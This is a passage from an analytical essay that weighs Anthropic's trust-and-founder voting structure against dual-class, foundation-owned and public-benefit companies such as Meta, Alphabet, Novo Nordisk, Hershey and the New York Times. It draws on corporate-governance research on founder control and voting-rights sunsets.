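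Class B holders also elect 51% of SpaceX's directors for as long as any Class B share exists, as the Council of Institutional Investors pointed out in a letter to the company (CII 2026). The council represents pension funds and other large shareholders, and opposes unequal voting rights in general. Anthropic likewise reserves a majority of its board seats for one class of stock, but its trustees hold that class while its founders dominate the general vote. At SpaceX, Musk holds both powers.

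Formally, Dario Amodei is much easier to remove than Musk or Zuckerberg, but Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 shows that people with the legal power to remove a chief executive might still lose.

Alphabet's founders depend the most on each other for voting control. Alphabet reports that Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%. If they disagreed, Page would need just under half of everyone else's votes to win, and Brin slightly more than half. Outside shareholders could decide the result, much as Anthropic's Class A holders could if its founders were deadlocked.

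As long as the founders agree, outside shareholders have little influence. Shareholders at Alphabet and Meta have proposed giving every share one vote, phased in over up to seven years, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* and *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. At Alphabet's June 2026 meeting, the proposal received 31% of the votes, but an estimated 96% excluding the insiders' ten-vote shares. Meta's shareholders also rejected a slate of outside proposals in 2026, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI*.

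Meta does not report voting results by share class, so readers must estimate how its other investors voted. Some shareholders asked it to publish the breakdown, in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Anthropic could voluntarily publish its own results by share class. This would cost almost nothing and would show the founders how many of the public investors' votes went against them.

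### What control lets a founder do

Musk controlled both companies when SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. One Motley Fool writer argued that the deal was good for xAI but diluted SpaceX's other shareholders, and that Musk could now use SpaceX stock to buy Tesla at a high price while keeping his majority, though the Tesla deal is speculation. Critics of unequal voting rights worry about mergers like this, where a founder controls both sides. At Anthropic, the Trust's directors could stop such a deal.

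Meta is a better test of long-term projects. Its virtual reality division, Reality Labs, lost about $77 billion from 2021 through 2025, and outside shareholders had no way to end the spending. According to Meta, $100 invested in its stock at the end of 2020 was worth $44 two years later. By the end of 2025 it was worth $243, while the same amount invested in Meta's peer group was worth $445. Supporters can say that Zuckerberg needed protection from investors who would have forced him out when the stock was at its lowest, but critics can answer that those investors would have been right about virtual reality. The peer group's higher returns slightly favor the critics.

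Zuckerberg owned 13.5% of the stock, so he bore about $10 billion of the $77 billion loss. After fulfilling their pledges, Anthropic's founders would together bear less than $1.6 billion of a similar loss.

Giving away stock would also reduce Zuckerberg's control of Meta. If he gave away 80% of his shares and they converted to one vote each, his portion of the votes would fall from 60.8% to about 22%. A founder with ten votes per share needs more than an eleventh of all the stock, or about 9.1%, to keep a majority when everyone else has one vote per share, a minimum that doesn't apply to Anthropic's founders.

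### Returns after a listing

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has compiled data on US public offerings since 1980. Lichtenberg reported that, over their first three years, technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This gap of about 21 points suggests that unequal votes are not always a bad deal for buyers.

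It is weaker evidence that unequal votes caused the higher returns. Founders with the most promising companies have the most bargaining power, so they are more likely to get extra votes. Investors might have done even better if the same founders had accepted ordinary shares. Three years is also a short time to judge an arrangement that can last decades.

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick compiled a comprehensive list of US companies with two classes of stock from the mid-1990s to 2002, and separated insiders' share of the votes from their share of the profits. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits, and less when insiders had more votes. A method meant to test whether ownership and voting power caused these differences gave similar estimates, but with less statistical certainty.

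This makes sense, because a founder with a large financial stake bears much of the loss from any mistake, while extra votes make the founder harder to remove after making one. In a related study, Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie (2009) found that as the gap between votes and ownership widened, chief executives were paid more and companies made more acquisitions that reduced shareholders' wealth.

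The gap between the founders' votes and their equity at Anthropic is far outside the usual range. Insiders in the Gompers study typically had about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. Anthropic's founders have a similar share of the general vote but only about 9% of the stock, which their pledges would reduce to under 2%. The Next Web reported before the filing that Dario Amodei's stake was among the smallest of any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades. If the pattern in the study continued that far, Anthropic's outside shareholders would have good reason to worry, but too few companies have had a gap this wide for anyone to know whether it does.

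The effects also seem to change as a company ages. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared dual-class US companies that had listed since 1980 with similar companies that had one class of stock. On average, the dual-class companies were worth more at the time of the offering, but the premium disappeared within about six to nine years and then became a discount. Founders often sell stock during those years while keeping their votes, so the gap between votes and ownership that Gompers and colleagues measured tends to grow.

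Together, these studies suggest that buyers should worry more about 2035 than 2027. By then, Anthropic's founders would probably have given away much of their stock, and the company would have reached the age at which the premium has usually disappeared.

### Should the extra votes expire?

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that a founder's extra votes should end after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the founder vote to extend them. A founder who was the best person to run a young company may be a poor choice 20 years later, when the market and the founder have changed. Founders also have little reason to give up control, even when it would benefit everyone else.

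The smaller a controlling founder's stake, the less reason the founder has to give up control when doing so would make the company more valuable. Suppose that ending the founder's control would make Lantern Robotics worth $100 million more, and that the founder values being in charge at $8 million. A founder with 20% of the stock would gain $20 million by giving up control, so it would be rational to do so. With 5%, the gain would be only $5 million, so the founder would rationally keep control, costing the other shareholders $95 million.

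Some evidence supports putting an expiry date on special voting rights. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported on more than 150 companies that had listed with unequal votes over 15 years. Seven or more years after listing, companies whose special voting rights had no expiry date traded at a significant discount to those whose rights had one. But founders who agree to an expiry date may be more confident or responsible to begin with, so the expiry date may not explain all of the difference.

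Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defended founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), arguing that a founder may see value in a plan that investors can't verify, and needs secure control to carry it out. A decision to hold back an AI model on safety grounds fits this description well, since the evidence may be confidential and investors can't observe a disaster that was prevented. Their argument works best when the founder has a large financial stake and so loses money if the plan fails.

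In *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon criticized sunsets that end a founder's control after a fixed number of years. They argued that nobody knows the right number for a given company, and that a good founder could lose control in the middle of an important project. They were more sympathetic to sunsets tied to events, such as the founder leaving or selling most of the stock. Anthropic's founders lose their special vote once fewer than three of them remain, but no sunset applies if they sell most of their stock.

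Musk's defense of his control is compatible with a time limit on it. He told The Economist in July that he needed to focus on the long term, which he defined as five to ten years, according to Webull. A ten-year sunset would let him keep control for that whole period. Such a sunset can work smoothly, as it did at the software developer Veeva Systems. Its ten-vote shares became ordinary shares in October 2023, ten years after it listed, and its founder stayed on as chief executive.

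A fixed sunset, under which the founders' special voting power would expire unless shareholders voted to renew it, would suit Anthropic better than it would suit most companies. The Trust would still elect most of the board if that power lapsed, so the mission would not depend on the vote. Every ten years or so, the founders would have to persuade other investors that they were still good stewards. The founders' strongest objection is that those investors might refuse because the founders had put safety ahead of profit.

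### Companies that foundations own

The best evidence on foundation ownership comes from Denmark, where foundations control several of the largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, has studied such companies for three decades.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen and three colleagues, found that Danish companies owned by foundations changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. A widely quoted estimate from this research is that about 60% of them survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies. In a 2004 study of companies listed in Copenhagen, Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that those owned by foundations did no worse than others on stock returns, accounting profits or market value.

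The second result is surprising if companies need owners who profit personally. Foundations have no shareholders, and their directors don't get richer when the company does well, so by the usual account of incentives, foundation-owned companies should have performed poorly.

The survival figures are harder to interpret, because founders tend to give a company to a foundation only after it has succeeded. J. C. Jacobsen started Carlsberg in 1847 and set up its foundation in 1876. The foundation took over the brewery after he died in 1887, when the brewery was already 40 years old.

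In a hypothetical group of 100 new companies, 20 reach the age of 25 and ten reach 40, so a new company has a 10% chance of reaching 40 and a 25-year-old company has a 50% chance. If founders gave companies to foundations only at 25, about half of foundation-owned companies would reach 40 even if the foundations did nothing useful. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing companies of similar age and size, but they can't observe everything that makes a founder choose a foundation. For example, a founder who chooses one out of concern for the company's survival has probably been running it cautiously all along.

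Long survival isn't always good either. A company that replaces its managers less often may be patient, or it may be keeping bad ones.

Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can act quickly. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the company's stock and 77% of its votes. By 2025 Novo Nordisk had lost its lead in obesity drugs to Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak. The foundation wanted to replace much of the board, and the board preferred a smaller change. In October 2025 the chair and six other directors announced that they would leave. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became the company's chair the next month.

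This is real as well as formal authority. Sørensen had run Novo Nordisk for 16 years, so he didn't depend on its managers to explain the business. None of Anthropic's trustees has comparable knowledge of Anthropic. Sørensen also chairs both the foundation and the company, as Bret Taylor does at OpenAI, which suggests that shared leadership doesn't always make a foundation passive. But the dispute was over commercial performance, and it is harder for a foundation to intervene when doing so would reduce profits.

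### The sale that Hershey's trustees abandoned

The best-known American case shows that legal control can give an owner little power once the public takes an interest. In 2002, a charitable trust for the Milton Hershey School, which educates children from poor families, held about 31% of the Hershey chocolate company's stock and 77% of its votes. More than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey stock, and the trust's plan to sell the company became public that July.

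Employees and residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, protested the sale. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, obtained a court order temporarily blocking it. Wrigley, the chewing gum company, had offered about $12.5 billion. In September the trustees voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale.

Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff's *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, after allowing for movements in the wider market. The share price had risen from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the planned sale, then fell to $65 after the trustees abandoned it. Klick and Sitkoff thought the school's children had lost too, because the trust could have spread its money over safer investments.

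The estimate counts only investors' losses. The town might have lost its largest employer, and many people would think an attorney general should consider that. Still, outside shareholders owned more than two-thirds of Hershey but had no part in the decision, and the trustees couldn't carry out their own decision even with 77% of the votes.

OpenAI is more exposed to this kind of pressure than Anthropic because two elected attorneys general supervise its foundation. They could stop its directors from abandoning the mission for profit, or from doing something sensible but unpopular. Anthropic's trustees answer to no such official, so they are freer to act, but nobody with public authority can stop them from acting badly.

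### How listed public benefit corporations have fared

Publicly traded public benefit corporations (PBCs) have a short and mixed record. Vital Farms, which sells pasture-raised eggs, listed in 2020 and nearly tripled its annual revenue by 2024. Veeva's shareholders approved its conversion to a PBC in 2021 with about 99% of the votes cast, and the company has remained very profitable. The shoe company Allbirds lost more than 90% of its market value within three years of going public in 2021, and the indoor vegetable grower AppHarvest went bankrupt in 2023.

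The failures are weak evidence about the effects of public benefit status, because many young consumer brands and indoor farms that went public around 2021 as ordinary corporations did just as badly. We can't infer much from the successes either, since a board whose company sells better eggs or good software rarely has to choose between its mission and its revenue.

Two companies that were not Delaware PBCs came closer to a real test. Etsy, the marketplace for handmade goods, listed in 2015 with a private certification for socially responsible companies. It would have had to become a PBC to keep the certification. Activist investors attacked its spending, the board replaced the chief executive in May 2017, and later that year Etsy decided to give up the certification.

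The French food company Danone adopted a similar legal status, *entreprise à mission*, in June 2020, with more than 99% of shareholder votes cast in favour. Shareholders were much less willing to accept lower profits than its rivals earned. Less than nine months later, under pressure from investment funds unhappy with its returns, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the change. Danone kept the status.

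Both cases support Anthropic's original reasoning that a stated purpose is not enough when ordinary investors elect the board, but they don't show that a trust would have done better. Danone's investors had a legitimate complaint about its weak results, and trustees might have protected a chief executive who deserved to be removed. xAI was private when it dropped its benefit status, and it had a controlling founder and no activist investors.

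### The closest match is a newspaper

For decades, a trust of the Ochs-Sulzberger family has elected most of the New York Times Company's directors. The trust owns nearly all of the Class B shares, which elect about 70% of the board. Public shareholders elect the rest. The trust aims to keep the newspaper independent.

In 2007 a Morgan Stanley fund campaigned against the arrangement, and holders of 42% of the public shares withheld their votes from the directors they were entitled to elect. The family kept control, and the fund sold its stake that autumn. The shares fell below $5 in early 2009, then rose above $50 by the end of 2020 as the paper built a large subscription business. Investors with full voting rights might have sold or broken up the company when its shares were at their lowest, but they might also have pushed it to change sooner.

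Even this case differs from Anthropic in two important ways. The family trust exists partly for the family, whose members own valuable stock, while Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. Also, Anthropic's founders can fill all three of the board seats that its trustees don't, while no single group controls the remaining votes at the Times, where public shareholders choose about 30% of the directors.

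The studies of founder control mostly cover people who could choose the whole board, and the Danish studies cover foundations that rely on their companies' dividends for income. None of them examines a company where trustees with no money at stake choose most of the directors, while the founders run the company and hold most of the other votes.

The research on founders therefore probably overstates the danger that Anthropic's founders will use their votes to enrich themselves, because the Trust's directors can refuse a self-serving deal. It may understate the danger that the trustees will be slow to act, since they lose nothing financially by waiting. Novo Nordisk's foundation had a reason to act within months because it needed the company to recover so that it could keep making grants.
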